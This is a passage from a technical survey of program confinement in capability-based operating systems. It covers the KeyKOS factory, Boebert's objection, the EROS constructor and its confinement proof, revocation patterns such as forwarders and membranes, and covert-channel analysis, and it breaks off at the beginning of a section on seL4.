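### A secret algorithm and secret data

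Rajunas and colleagues consider the owner of a secret algorithm who wants to let others use it but not copy it. Someone else wants to run the algorithm on their own secret data without letting the algorithm's owner get a copy of the data.

The algorithm's owner installs the program in a factory, seals the factory and gives the data's owner a requestor's key. The data's owner runs the check using a factory that contains no holes. If the result is 0, the data's owner supplies a space bank and receives a key to a new program. The program and any copies it makes of the data use storage that belongs to the data's owner.

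A dishonest owner of the algorithm could install one more key, to a space bank of their own. The program could then get pages from that bank and copy the data into them, leaving the copies in storage that the algorithm's owner controls. But a space bank is a domain, and any key to a domain counts as a hole, so the check returns 1 and the data's owner can reject the factory before handing over any data.

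An honest program does not need such a key, because it can use the bank that its customer supplies.

The factory also protects the algorithm's owner. The data's owner gets only a key that can send messages to the new program but can't give access to its code. The factory also requires an official space bank, one that the system provides. Otherwise a customer could write a bank that secretly kept keys to the nodes it supplied, and use them to read the algorithm inside the new program.

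Debugging could have weakened both protections, since someone has to look inside a program that fails. KeyKOS requires two keys for this, one from the builder and one from the customer, so neither can look inside alone. The builder can get a key to the service that created the program's domain, but this key gives no access to a particular program unless the customer also hands over a key to that program.

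The factory leaves some risks for both the customer and the builder. The program may return wrong answers, which is the other danger in Lampson's account of the problem. The builder can also pass information to the program, as on Hydra, by keeping a read-write key to a page that the program reads through a sensory key. In the version that most of the patent describes, the builder could delete the code while a customer's program was using it. Hardy proposed a locking feature to prevent this. The factory also doesn't stop a customer from working out part of the algorithm by running the program on many inputs.

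Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is better known for its account of a program tricked into misusing its own rights, but it also mentions these patented facilities as a defence against Trojan horses, programs that secretly work against their users. The EROS constructor later took over the factory's role.

### Boebert's objection

Military security sorts information into levels. A program at a high level may read low-level data, but it must not write anything that a low-level program can read. In 1984 Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine cannot enforce this rule. Suppose that a low-level program can read and write a segment of memory, and that a high-level program can only read it. On a machine that stores capabilities in ordinary memory, a secret can leak in three steps:

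1. The low-level program stores its write capability for the segment in the segment itself.
2. The high-level program reads the segment, as the rule allows, and obtains the write capability.
3. The high-level program writes the secret into the segment, and the low-level program reads it.

The machine has no reason to stop step 3, because the high-level program holds a valid capability for what it does.

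Rajunas and colleagues describe the same worry in general terms. In a capability system, anyone who can use an object can usually let others use it too. Many people had concluded that such systems could not enforce a policy that users cannot override.

One proposed remedy was to add a security label to every capability and check it at each use. Rajunas and colleagues rejected this because it would slow the system and give up the principle that holding a key guarantees access. It would also put the policy in the kernel, where the objects it governs do not exist in any recognisable form. They preferred to let programs copy and pass keys freely but to limit where the keys could go.

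In KeyKOS, step 2 fails. If the segment consists of pages, it cannot hold a key, so the high-level program gets only bytes. The low-level program could put the key in a node instead, but if the high-level program has only a sense key to that node, it receives a read-only version of the key. The reply needs both features, because with separate pages and nodes but no sense keys, a high-level program with a fetch key to the node would get the write key intact.

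Boebert's argument is therefore sound for a machine on which reading can deliver a capability with its full authority, but KeyKOS is not such a machine. Secure Computing Corporation (1997), which assessed the security of several operating systems, similarly observed that the objection often assumes that a read capability can be used to gain write capabilities, which sensory keys prevent. The belief that capability systems cannot confine programs nevertheless persisted, and Miller and colleagues included it in their list of myths in 2003.

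Shapiro (2025), in *Hardware Coyotos variant?*, calls keeping keys out of ordinary memory one of the really painful limitations of the KeyKOS family. A program cannot pass keys on its stack, the area of memory normally used for inputs to subroutines, so libraries that handle keys are hard to write.

### Compartments

To enforce security levels, KeyKOS has to control whole groups of programs. A compartment is a group of objects whose keys to anything outside the group are all either sensory or approved. The simplest arrangement is to divide the system at setup into groups that hold no keys to each other. These groups then stay separate.

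Such complete isolation would be of little use, since people at a high level need to read low-level information. KeySAFE, a design for enforcing security policies on top of KeyKOS, therefore allows some keys to pass between compartments. Each compartment has a guard, a trusted program that handles its requests to the rest of the system. According to Secure Computing Corporation, a compartment at a higher level may receive only sensory keys from a lower one. Compartments at the same level may also share keys for writing to pages and segments. Ordinary domain keys may not pass between compartments, because programs could use them to pass further keys unchecked.

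Rajunas and colleagues also had to explain how an administrator could find out who has access to an object and withdraw that access. Finding out who has access required a database of all connections, and they had only a prototype. To make access withdrawable, a user can be given it through an intermediate object that the administrator can later destroy. This fails if the two sides have been able to exchange keys in the meantime, because they may have set up another route.

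### What had to be trusted

Confinement in KeyKOS depends on the system's own code, not on the confined program's behaviour. Rajunas and colleagues counted 25,000 lines of assembler in the kernel and another 25,000 lines in domains outside it. The code outside the kernel included the official space bank, the factory creator, the service behind all creators of domains, the program that checks users' identities at login, and the user directory.

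The patent has a shorter list. Hardy thought that, apart from the kernel, users needed to trust only the factory creator, the service behind all domain creators, and the service that makes the directories of holes. Users could test everything else using these three. The longer list seems safer, because a faulty space bank could break the factory's confinement. If the bank allocated the same page to a confined program and to its builder, they would share memory that no check of the factory's keys would reveal.

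Rajunas and colleagues claimed that the usual storage channels, such as shared files and variables, did not exist in KeyKOS because programs share nothing unless someone arranges it. They admitted to several timing channels:

- A program can measure how long it takes to read a shared read-only page, and so tell whether the page was already in memory.
- It can measure how long another domain takes to answer, which shows whether that domain was in memory and ready to run.
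- It can observe whether a shared service is busy.

The first channel uses a kind of key the factory check accepts. The builder may be able to read the same page of code as the confined program. The program reads the page to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0, and the builder then times an access to the page. Rajunas and colleagues replied that other activity on the machine would tend to obscure these signals, and that the delay might be hard to distinguish from ordinary scheduling. But with the kind of coding Lampson had mentioned, the program could still leak data despite the noise, only more slowly.

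They blamed these channels mostly on the underlying hardware, in particular the system clock. Their solution was to give each program a virtual clock in place of the real one. IBM had tried this experimentally but did not sell it. Eleven years later, Secure Computing Corporation wrote that it knew of no published results from a significant search for covert channels in KeyKOS.

The case for the factory was also informal. *Security in KeyKOS* contains no theorem and argues from the design that keys can't get out. In the patent, the inventor only expresses a belief that the security of the basic architecture "can be proven". Key Logic, the company that took over KeyKOS in 1985, later listed a formal security model among its publications.

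Secure Computing Corporation's assessors found the patent's account hard to evaluate. Creating a factory involves at least nine domains as well as the kernel, and the assessors complained that nobody had explained which of these each side must trust, or for what. The complaint is slightly unfair, because the patent names three trusted domains and explains how factories recognise one another. But it never states exactly what each domain must guarantee, and a proof would need those guarantees as assumptions.

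The assessors sketched a possible proof for KeySAFE's compartments. For complete isolation, the only key from a compartment to an outside object should be the one to its guard. A proof would show that this holds when the system creates a compartment, and that no use of a key can make it false. They divided the second part into 12 cases, according to who uses the key (a program in a compartment, a trusted program or the kernel) and which of four types of key it is. A few cases are easy. For example, if a program in a compartment calls an ordinary domain, both must already be in the same compartment. Most of the others would require inspecting every possible operation. Even then the proof would cover only keys, and the assessors expected data to be much harder because it can pass in many more ways.

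## The EROS confinement proof, 1999 to 2000

The designers of KeyKOS argued that a factory's products could not leak, but did not prove it. A proof came with EROS, which Heiser (2002) describes in lecture notes as a redesign of KeyKOS. EROS keeps KeyKOS's division into pages and nodes. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* (Shapiro 1996) describes it as a pure capability system with less than 64 kilobytes of privileged code. In *EROS*, Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) found that its basic operations generally performed about as well as similar ones in Linux, although most people expected such a design to be slow. A year later, Shapiro and Weber published *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism*, which proves that the system's check on new programs is correct.

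### From factory to constructor

EROS replaced the factory with the constructor. Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, explained it to a mailing list for developers of the GNU Hurd, another operating system. The steps are:

1. The developer's linker, the tool that turns compiled code into a runnable program, builds an image of the program in memory.
2. The linker calls the metaconstructor, a trusted service open to everyone. It hands over a space bank and a schedule capability, which provides processor time, and receives a new, empty constructor.
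3. The linker installs the program's capabilities one at a time and specifies where in the new process each one belongs.
4. The linker seals the constructor. Nobody can add capabilities after that, and only now will the constructor create processes.
5. A customer who finds the sealed constructor in a directory asks it a question: would a new process hold any capability to the outside world that the customer did not supply?
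6. If the answer is "no", the customer hands over a space bank and a schedule capability. The constructor builds the process from the customer's storage, installs the developer's capabilities and starts it. The process then sends the customer a capability for itself.

Shapiro's example is a phone book program whose developer must not see the entries. The customer chooses half of the program's initial capabilities, so a way to reach the developer could only be in the other half. The constructor received every capability in that half during step 3, and it can report in constant time whether any of them provides such a way. The customer checks before the process exists, so no private data is at risk if one does. Shapiro added that this way of starting a program is significantly faster than fork and exec, the usual pair of calls on Unix.

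A customer who has the program's code and needs nothing else from the developer can start the process directly and choose all its capabilities, without using a constructor. The constructor is useful when two parties each contribute something. In GNU's account, one party supplies the code through the metaconstructor, and the other supplies the memory and processor time and receives the process.

The new process may therefore hold capabilities that its customer lacks. Brian Brunswick, a reader of the list, thought this resembled setuid, a Unix facility that runs a program with its owner's rights instead of its user's. Shapiro replied that the constructor has no special privilege and can pass on only the capabilities it holds. By contrast, a setuid program that runs as the administrator can reach almost everything on the machine.

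### Recognising a genuine constructor

As in KeyKOS, the customer has to know that the answer comes from the real service, not an imitation. EROS lets every constructor identify the processes it has created. Constructors are processes created by the metaconstructor, so the customer can ask the metaconstructor whether it created a given constructor.

The customer must then be sure of the metaconstructor. The software that sets up user accounts gives each account a capability for the metaconstructor, and the administrator cannot change that capability. Shapiro called this the end of the chain of trust, since anyone who distrusts it should not be running EROS.

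Shapiro conceded that an attacker can still fool a customer. The attacker must get the customer to call a false constructor while also getting some program the customer relies on to use a false metaconstructor. Where users are inexperienced, an administrator could prevent this by letting only the software installer make new constructors.

EROS also guards against false space banks by authenticating the bank every time it creates a process. According to Shapiro, the shell runs the confinement check all the time, but most other programs run it only in special cases, such as before running untrusted code. The check is transitive, so a single check by the shell covers everything a new program starts with, including any constructors it can call. Nearly all EROS programs were confined, whether or not anyone checked.

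### No list of exceptions

A KeyKOS customer could accept some holes by listing them in a reference factory. The EROS constructor offers only what Shapiro called the absolute test, which a program fails if the developer has installed even one hole.

Shapiro gave two reasons for dropping the list. The first was that KeyKOS programs had rarely used it and nobody working on EROS had found a case that needed it. The second was Hardy's patent. The EROS designers could not find documented earlier work that would let them get around this part of the patent, although Shapiro later learned that such work existed. By 2005 the patent had expired, and Shapiro was willing to add the comparison if it ever became useful.

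The comparison would let an administrator approve a channel without giving anyone access to it. The administrator could put capabilities for the local printers into a set that never returns its members, only yes-or-no answers about other sets. A customer who held no printer capability could then accept a program that prints. Shapiro advised against encouraging most users to extend such a set, because in practice their judgements about whom to trust would endanger them.

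### The weak right

The constructor can answer its question only if it can tell a harmless capability from a hole. It relies on the weak right, the EROS counterpart of the KeyKOS sense key. When a program reads a capability through a weak one, the kernel delivers a weakened version of what is in the slot:

- A capability for a node becomes a read-only, weak capability for the same node.
- A capability for a page becomes a read-only capability for the same page.
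- A capability for sending messages to a process becomes void, which means that it gives no rights.

According to Heiser, EROS weakens a capability in the same way when a program writes it through a weak one. The constructor's test concerns weak capabilities that are also read-only, and from here on "weak" means both.

Suppose that node A holds a read-write capability for node B, and B holds one for node C. C holds three capabilities: a read-write capability for a page, a capability for sending messages to a mail program, and a read-write capability that leads back to A. A program starts with a weak capability for A and reads everything it can:

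| The program reads from | Capability in the slot | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read-write, for B | Weak, for B |
| B | Read-write, for C | Weak, for C |
| C | Read-write, for the page | Read-only, for the page |
| C | Send, for the mail program | Void |
| C | Read-write, for A | Weak, for A |

The program never receives a capability that it can write or send through. Following the loop again only returns it to a weak capability for A. A longer chain would not help either. Each read through a weak capability yields one that is weak, read-only or void, so the next read is limited in the same way. This holds even if the owner of B puts a new read-write capability in B while the program is running.

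Two readers of the mailing list saw a possible gap, in which a server offers a "read-only" capability for some new type of object but secretly saves whatever its callers send. Marcus Brinkmann asked whether a program could break out of confinement with such a server's help. Shapiro replied that it could not, because the weak right turns every capability for sending messages to a process into a void one, even if the server offers it as read-only. Only the kernel's own types of object can count as read-only.

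This makes the rule safe but rigid. A well-behaved dictionary server that stores nothing still counts as a hole, because the kernel cannot verify that it is well behaved. Shapiro considered letting the kernel recognise certain servers as trustworthy but rejected the idea. He expected people to abuse it quickly, and thought that a system that had it would fail even a poor security evaluation. It would also have broken a rule of the whole KeyKOS family, that the kernel's correctness never depends on programs outside it.

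### What Shapiro and Weber proved

Shapiro and Weber treat confinement as a limit on change. A confined program and everything it creates must not change anything outside themselves except through channels that the customer authorised. This limit also covers overt leaks of data, because a confined program can openly give data to another program only by altering something, such as a file, a shared page or the other program's memory.

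To prove such a requirement, they needed a model of the protection state and an operational semantics, which defines exactly how each operation changes that state. They defined the set of everything that the program could change, judging from the capabilities that exist at the start, and proved that no execution changes anything outside that set. If a few initial checks on the new program succeed, the set contains nothing outside the program except what the customer authorised, so no execution can break confinement. The result holds for a broad class of capability systems that includes EROS.

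### The induction in a small model

The reasoning can be followed by hand in a much smaller model, which is an illustration and not Shapiro and Weber's own. The protection state lists the processes, nodes and pages that exist, and the capabilities that each process and node holds. A process can perform five operations:

| Operation | Right needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read | Copies data or a capability out of the target |
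| Weak read | Weak | Does the same, but the kernel weakens the capability |
| Write | Write | Puts data, or a copy of a capability the process holds, into the target |
| Send | Send | Delivers data and copies of capabilities to another process |
| Create | None | Adds an empty process, node or page, over which the creator has every right |

A customer wants to run a tax program. The developer has installed weak capabilities for the code and for a table of tax rates. The customer adds a read-only capability for a page that holds the income figures, and a read-write capability for an empty page M, where the program will write the tax form. The customer will communicate with the program only through these two pages.

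Call the new process, its storage and anything they later give rise to "the box". The claim is that the program can change only the box and M. The proof uses two conditions:

1. Every capability held in the box is for something in the box, is for M, or is weak. (A read-only capability for a page counts as weak.)
2. Nothing outside the box holds a capability for anything inside it.

Both conditions are true at the start. The constructor answered "no", so all the developer's capabilities are weak, and the customer's two capabilities also fit condition 1. Condition 2 is true because the storage is new and came from a genuine space bank. (The model leaves out the bank and the constructor themselves, which are trusted.)

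The next step is to show that if both conditions are true before an operation, they are still true after it. The most interesting case is the weak read, in which a process in the box reads a slot through a weak capability. The slot may be in the developer's node, and the developer may have just filled it. If the slot holds a read-write capability for another of the developer's nodes, the process receives a weak capability for that node. If the slot holds a capability for sending messages to the developer, the process receives a void one. Condition 1 allows both results. Nothing outside the box has gained a capability, so condition 2 is also still true.

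Now suppose the process writes. It needs the write right, which no weak capability carries, so by condition 1 the target must be M or in the box. If the target is in the box, the process can only put in a copy of a capability the box already held. If the target is M, it can only put in data, because M is a page.

The remaining cases are shorter:

- **Read.** A process in the box can read at full strength only from the box or from M. Whatever capability it finds was already in the box.
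- **Send.** A process in the box can send only to other processes in the box.
- **Create.** Whatever a process in the box creates is in the box too, and so are the rights over it.
- **Any operation by an outside process.** By condition 2, it cannot read from the box or put anything into it, and it has no capability for the box to pass on.

The two conditions therefore hold after any number of operations. A process can change an existing object or another process only by writing or sending. The box has write and send rights only over its own contents and M, so every change the program makes is in the box or in M. No outside process can read the box, so the income figures can leave openly only through M, and the customer decides who may read M.

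### Where the proof would fail

The constructor's check must not accept ordinary read-only capabilities, which work like the KeyKOS fetch key. Suppose it did, and the developer installed one for an empty node R. After the program starts, the developer stores a capability for sending messages to a mail program in R. The confined program reads that capability at full strength and mails out the income figures. The proof's case for reading then fails, because the process can read at full strength from a node outside the box.

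Inspecting R before the program started would have revealed nothing wrong, since R was empty. The constructor must therefore base its decision on the rights in the capability itself, not on what the capability leads to at that moment. This is also why the check can be so quick.

The customer can also break the conditions. In EROS the customer receives a capability for the new process, and can use that capability to send the process more capabilities, or can give it to someone else. Brunswick asked whether confinement depended on assumptions about such additional access. Shapiro answered that the constructor's test establishes an initial condition. If the customer later sends the program a capability for a network connection, the program may use it. This does not contradict the theorem, because the customer has authorised the new channel.

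### The design and the code

A Cambridge Computer Laboratory reading list describes the result as a proof that the EROS confinement mechanism "uses a correct test of confinement". The theorem is about a model of EROS, not the kernel's code. If a programming error in the kernel let a program write through a weak capability, the real system would leak even though the theorem would still be true of the model.

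In 2005 Brunswick asked whether the mechanism did what it was supposed to, and Shapiro said that it did. Besides the proof, he cited fairly extensive model checking of the actual code, which had confirmed that it matched the formal model. Model checking uses a program to search a system's possible behaviours for violations of a stated property. Shapiro agreed that there could certainly still be bugs, but considered EROS better off than POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. POSIX has no comprehensive definition of correct behaviour, so nobody could ever show that it is correct.

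The comparison is partly fair, since proving that code meets a specification requires a clear specification. But writing a specification and searching for violations does not prove that the code meets it. *Toward a Verified, Secure, General-Purpose Microkernel*, by Shapiro, Northup and colleagues, still presented a verified kernel as work in progress in August 2004. The first proof of comparable properties to cover a kernel's code was for seL4, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues.

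Shapiro thought confinement mattered most for its effect on how people design software. Programmers who know their program must pass the check divide it into parts that need few capabilities, which also makes faults easier to isolate and test. He doubted that developers would keep to this structure unless the system checked it. He offered this as an architect's opinion and said the benefit was hard to measure.

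### Confining authority but not data

The theorem covers only overt channels. Its model contains no clock, processor load or disk delays, so it cannot represent a program that signals by varying how hard it works. In the messages that Brunswick quotes, Shapiro accepted that covert channels have no general solution. He said that they prevent the absolute confinement of data but not of authority, by which he meant capabilities.

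Brunswick took this to mean that confinement is only about capabilities. "Not quite," Shapiro replied, since confinement covers overt communication of both kinds. The position comes to this:

| | Overt channels | Covert channels |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Confinement stops them | They cannot pass |
| Data | Confinement stops it | It can leak |

Capabilities cannot pass through a covert channel because such a channel carries only bits. The kernel holds the capability itself, so the sender has no bits that would help the receiver obtain it, and the receiver has no operation that turns bits into a capability.

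Shapiro pointed out that this is true only where the kernel protects capabilities. Some systems represent a capability as a long secret number, and anyone who knows the number can use the capability. A covert channel that carries one bit per second can leak a 128-bit number in just over two minutes.

The strength of the claim depends on what "authority" means. In the wide sense, which Shapiro also used in this exchange, authority includes effects that a program causes through others, and this kind of authority can pass through a covert channel. Suppose a confined program may write to its customer's ledger, and an accomplice outside can exchange signals with it through the load on the machine. If the accomplice signals that entry 12 should be zero and the program makes the change, the accomplice has altered the ledger without ever holding a capability for it.

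Shapiro allowed for this case when he wrote that capabilities can be "proxied" over covert channels although they cannot leak. Permission is therefore the only thing EROS can confine absolutely. This still has practical value, because the accomplice loses access once the customer stops the confined program, whereas an accomplice who had obtained a capability could go on using it. In either case, stopping the program does not undo earlier data leaks.

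Shapiro also argued that covert channels allow only disclosure of information, not theft, because a program that holds the data has to send it. He concluded that a system can deal with viruses and hostile plugins without first solving the covert channel problem. Brunswick doubted that the distinction was useful, because an outsider might make an honest program disclose its data by exploiting a bug such as a buffer overflow, in which too much input overwrites a program's memory. Shapiro shared the concern and suggested that such bugs would be much rarer if the code that handles messages were generated from a formal description of the interface.

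That answer helps when the program holding the data is honest. A hostile plugin will disclose whatever it can, even if it has no bugs. Confinement stops it from damaging the user's other files or installing a back door, but if the user gives it a private document to display, it can still signal the contents through a covert channel to an accomplice on the same machine. Shapiro noted that an operating system can reduce covert channels without altering the programs it runs, because these channels arise from how the system shares the machine's resources.

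In a 1999 message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Shapiro objected to security policies that a system cannot enforce, because they lead users to misjudge their exposure. His example was two people, Fred and Mary, who can always talk to each other in the hall. The same objection would apply to a claim that a constructor keeps data secret, but the EROS constructor checks only capabilities.

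## Adding the behaviour of trusted programs, 2003 to 2010

The take-grant theorems and the EROS proof set limits that hold even if every program outside the trusted system is hostile. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argued that such limits are safe but often too loose, because real systems contain programs whose purpose is to restrict other programs. Anyone who treats these programs as hostile too will conclude that a policy can fail when the programs in fact enforce it. Miller and Shapiro called such errors "failures of conservatism" and blamed them for several false claims about what capability systems cannot do. For example, Chander, Dean and Mitchell called revocation (withdrawing access after granting it) infeasible in 2001, although Redell had described a way to do it in 1974.

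Miller and Shapiro also wrote, with slight exaggeration, that for 30 years formal work had reasoned only from the graph. Snyder's theft theorem assumes that owners refuse to grant a right, and Sandhu's trusted types restrict what a subject may copy. But neither model describes how a program responds to a message, which Redell's method depends on.

### A forwarder with a switch

Suppose that an editor wants to let a plugin use an address book for one job. If the editor hands over its own capability for the address book, it cannot take it back. Instead it creates two small objects, a forwarder and a switch, which share a variable containing that capability. They work as follows:

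1. The editor gives the plugin a capability for the forwarder and keeps the one for the switch.
2. The plugin asks the forwarder for a phone number. The forwarder sends the same request through the capability in the variable and returns the answer.
3. When the job is finished, the editor calls the switch, which empties the variable.
4. The plugin asks for another number. The forwarder has nowhere to send the request, so it fails.

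Listing only the plugin's permissions does not reveal the revocation, because the plugin never held a capability for the address book and holds the same capability for the forwarder before and after step 3. A worst-case analysis of the arrows does not reveal it either. The forwarder can reach both the plugin and the address book, so a hostile forwarder could give the plugin the capability for the address book before step 3, and the plugin could then use it forever. Only someone who knows that the forwarder's code never hands over that capability can conclude that step 3 ends the plugin's access.

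The first kind of analysis can also be too optimistic. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro pointed out that the list would omit anyone who used the object through a forwarder. For example, if an editor sensibly limited its plugin's access by giving it a forwarder, the plugin would not appear on the officer's list.

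The address book's code matters too. If it answers a request with a capability for itself, the forwarder will pass that capability on like any other answer. Miller and Shapiro acknowledged that their simple version relies on the target not doing this.

They answered Boebert's objection in the same way, with a small program called a data diode. It has a writing side, which stores an integer, and a reading side, which returns the integer last stored. A low-level program gets only the writing side, and a high-level program gets only the reading side. Boebert's attack fails because it requires the low-level program to send a capability through the diode, which accepts only integers. The arrows alone cannot rule the attack out, because they do not show what the diode accepts.

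### Stating what a subject will do

Spiessens and Van Roy, in *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems*, used the forwarder to test how much behaviour a formal model could express. The take-grant model cannot express the forwarder's behaviour. If the plugin has the take right over the forwarder, it can take the capability for the address book. If the plugin has the grant right, it can give the forwarder a capability for the plugin itself, and the model must then allow the forwarder to grant the address book capability to the plugin.

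Their first replacement has only one right, the right to call another subject. What passes during a call depends on the behaviour of both sides, which the analyst describes with eight yes-or-no properties. For example, these describe a relay that lets data through in one direction and never passes a capability:

| | Hands over capabilities | Accepts capabilities | Hands over data | Accepts data |
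|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it calls another subject | No | No | Yes | No |
| When another subject calls it | No | No | No | Yes |

The eight yes-or-no cells allow 256 combinations, and a program with unknown code gets "yes" in all eight. A capability passes only if one side has the right to call the other, one side hands over capabilities in its role as caller or callee, and the other side accepts them in its own role.

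This is enough for a data diode but still not for the forwarder. Suppose the address book may give the plugin a capability for a contact card, which lets the plugin send that contact a message. If the forwarder hands over capabilities when called, the plugin can get the card, but it can also get the address book. If the forwarder does not, the plugin can get neither.

Spiessens and Van Roy therefore let a subject's behaviour depend on what it has learned. In this version the forwarder follows three rules:

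- It calls only the address book.
- It passes to the address book only capabilities that it received from its callers.
- It returns to its callers only capabilities that it received from the address book.

The calculation assumes that the plugin and the card do everything they can, and that the address book never gives out a capability for itself. The forwarder fetches the card and returns it to the plugin. The plugin can send capabilities for itself, the card and the forwarder to the address book, and the plugin and the card can exchange everything they have. After that, no call adds anything new, and neither the plugin nor the card has a capability for the address book. If the address book's behaviour is unknown, the same calculation ends with the plugin holding that capability. The editor must not hand it over either, so the result depends on the forwarder, the address book and the editor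 all behaving as stated.

Facts in this model only accumulate, so it cannot directly represent the moment when the switch turns the forwarder off. Spiessens and Van Roy proposed representing the forwarder as two subjects, one for its behaviour before it is switched off and one for its behaviour afterwards. The analyst would then check that everything between the address book and the plugin passes through the first subject. If it does, switching the forwarder off cuts the connection. They left this check for future work.

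### Saturated configurations

Subjects can create more subjects without limit, which could make the calculation endless. For the model with eight properties, Spiessens and Van Roy proved that creation adds no flow of capabilities or data among the original subjects if two conditions hold:

1. Every subject that creates others has the right to call itself.
2. No created subject has a "yes" that its creator lacks.

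The proof replaces each created subject with its original ancestor. Any capability that passes through the descendant could also have passed through the ancestor, because the ancestor can do everything the descendant can. Spiessens and Van Roy call a configuration saturated if creating subjects doesn't let capabilities spread any further.

An analyst can saturate any configuration by adding the missing rights to self-calls and giving each creator every "yes" that any of its descendants might have. The analyst can then ignore creation. With n subjects there are at most n² arrows, and arrows never disappear, so the calculation must end. The additions can create new flows but cannot remove any, so any flow that is impossible in the saturated configuration is also impossible in the original.

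Saturation causes extra false alarms. Suppose a guard holds a secret capability and never hands over capabilities, but creates a helper that does. Saturation gives the guard the helper's behaviour, so the analysis reports that the secret capability may escape. The analyst can avoid this by listing the helper as a separate subject from the start. Spiessens and Van Roy expected a similar theorem to hold for the version with rules, but had not yet proved it.

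In *Patterns of safe collaboration*, Spiessens developed the approach into SCOLL, a language for describing such arrangements, and SCOLLAR, a tool that solves safety problems stated in SCOLL.

### Membranes

The forwarder also can't revoke access to a contact card that the plugin received before the editor turned the switch, because the plugin holds a direct capability for the card. A membrane solves this by wrapping every capability that crosses it in either direction in a new forwarder, and one switch controls all of these forwarders. If the address book returns a capability for itself, the plugin gets only a wrapped one, so revocation no longer depends on the address book's code.

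In *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, Murray tested membranes with CSP, a mathematical notation for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. In the model, trusted programs follow their code step by step. An untrusted program starts with a set of capabilities, may send any of them through any other at any time, and adds whatever it receives to the set. A tool called FDR searches for a sequence of messages that violates the stated security property. For a small system with a membrane, FDR confirmed that the program on one side could never get a direct capability for anything on the other side.

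For the version with a switch, the result depended on the type of system. The property was that no request passes through the membrane once the switch has reported that it is off. This held in a programming language that runs one object at a time. In an operating system such as EROS, where programs run simultaneously, FDR found a way to violate it:

1. The plugin calls the membrane.
2. The membrane checks the switch, which is still on.
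3. The editor turns the switch off, and the switch confirms this.
4. The membrane, which has already made its check, forwards the request.

Murray (2010), in *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, showed that membranes in such systems still satisfy a weaker revocation property.

A second pattern failed more seriously. A sealer puts a capability in a box, and only a program with both the box and the matching unsealer should be able to get the capability out. In the version Murray tested, the unsealer empties a shared slot, calls the box, and reads what the box puts there. If programs run simultaneously, one that has the unsealer but no box can pass the unsealer a capability for itself in place of the box. If the holder of the real box calls that box while the unsealer is waiting, the box puts its contents in the slot and the unsealer gives them to the wrong program.

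FDR also reported a violation in the one-at-a-time setting, but this was a false alarm because it required a program to return from calls in an order that the languages in question forbid. Once Murray excluded that order, the pattern passed the check.

Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy (2005), in *Capability confinement by membranes*, proposed making membranes part of a programming language, so that code inside a membrane can use only values created there or explicitly exported to it. This makes confinement easier to prove, because only exports can weaken it. But code can then name objects that it is not allowed to use, which could bring back the confused deputy problem. Jaradin and colleagues also warned that an attacker might prevent revocation by cutting off access to the switch. A proof that access ends once the switch is off does not guarantee that the editor can always reach it.

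### Checking a data diode for leaks

All these checks concern capabilities and messages. Murray also checked whether a data diode could leak information backwards. The basic structure of this check came from his supervisor, Gavin Lowe. It tests for noninterference, which means that nothing the high-level program does can change what the low-level program observes.

Suppose a diode holds one item and refuses another until someone has read the first. The low-level program writes an item and then tries to write a second. The second write succeeds only if the high-level program has read the first item. The high-level program can therefore pass one bit per item to the low-level program without sending it a message. This resembles Lampson's leak through file locks. Spiessens and Van Roy had warned that a diode could leak if one of its users could observe how another used it, but programmers using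 their model had to notice such cases themselves.

Murray first had to solve a problem with the test. Because the two programs can do anything, the model includes a case in which the low-level program acts only after the high-level one has sent a message to itself. Standard tests count this as a leak, although no message passes between the programs and no diode could stop it. Murray therefore assumed that objects influence one another only through messages, so the test considers only cases in which an object's past messages fully determine what it can do next.

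Miller and Shapiro's diode overwrites the old item instead of refusing the new one, so it does not have the fault described above. A check with FDR nevertheless revealed covert channels in a diode from Miller's 2006 thesis. Murray corrected that diode and extended the analysis from a small system to one with any number of high-level and low-level objects. Because of the assumption about messages, the analysis still does not cover signals sent through the clock or the load on the machine.

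Later researchers proved similar properties for programming languages. *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, by Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, develops a proof method for a simplified JavaScript and applies it to a web page that gives an advertisement a restricted capability for its own part of the page.

### How much code to trust

The more programs an analyst assumes to behave as stated, the more the analysis can establish, and the more code someone has to verify. For the plugin, the choices are:

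| Code assumed correct, besides the kernel | What follows for the plugin |
|---|---|
| None | It may get permanent access to the address book |
| Editor, forwarder, switch and address book | It never gets a capability for the address book, but may keep contact cards |
| Editor, membrane and switch | It loses everything it got through the membrane, except that a request already past the check may still go through |

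The argument for relying on the graph alone is that the guarantees still hold if the programs change in any way. Miller and Shapiro agreed that a successful proof of this kind, such as the one for EROS, is robust because it does not need programs to cooperate. Murray's results strengthen the argument, because they showed faults in diodes and unsealers only a few lines long, and showed that the same unsealer was safe in one setting and unsafe in another.

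The argument for including behaviour is that a graph alone often gives no useful answer. For example, the take-grant model raises false alarms about programs that share a server. Miller and Shapiro expected programs that enforce security to be simple enough to analyse, and Murray's checks partly support this expectation, since a tool found the faults automatically.

The two approaches are closer than they may seem, because even the EROS proof assumes that the kernel behaves as its model describes. The weak right is in effect a read-only membrane inside the kernel. Membranes outside the kernel can enforce more varied policies, but each membrane is another program to verify, and the seL4 proofs also required special treatment of one trusted component. Miller and Shapiro advised assuming the worst of possible adversaries and relying on behaviour only for programs whose code one has reason to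 trust. Different users of one system can choose to rely on different programs. For example, the owner of a diode can rely on it without trusting a forwarder that one of the diode's users has placed in front of it.

The models of Spiessens, Van Roy and Murray also rely on handwritten descriptions of the forwarder and the diode. If a description contains a mistake, or the code later changes, a correct proof about the model may not apply to the program that runs.

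## The first machine-checked model of seL4, 2007 to 2009

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel for phones and other embedded devices, designed at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales. The name stands for "secure embedded L4", after an older family of kernels. Such devices often run millions of lines of untrusted code, sometimes a whole copy of Linux, next to a few programs that must not fail. The designers wanted a kernel that could keep these parts separate and was small enough to verify. Boyton (2009), in *A Verified Shared Capability Model*, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C.

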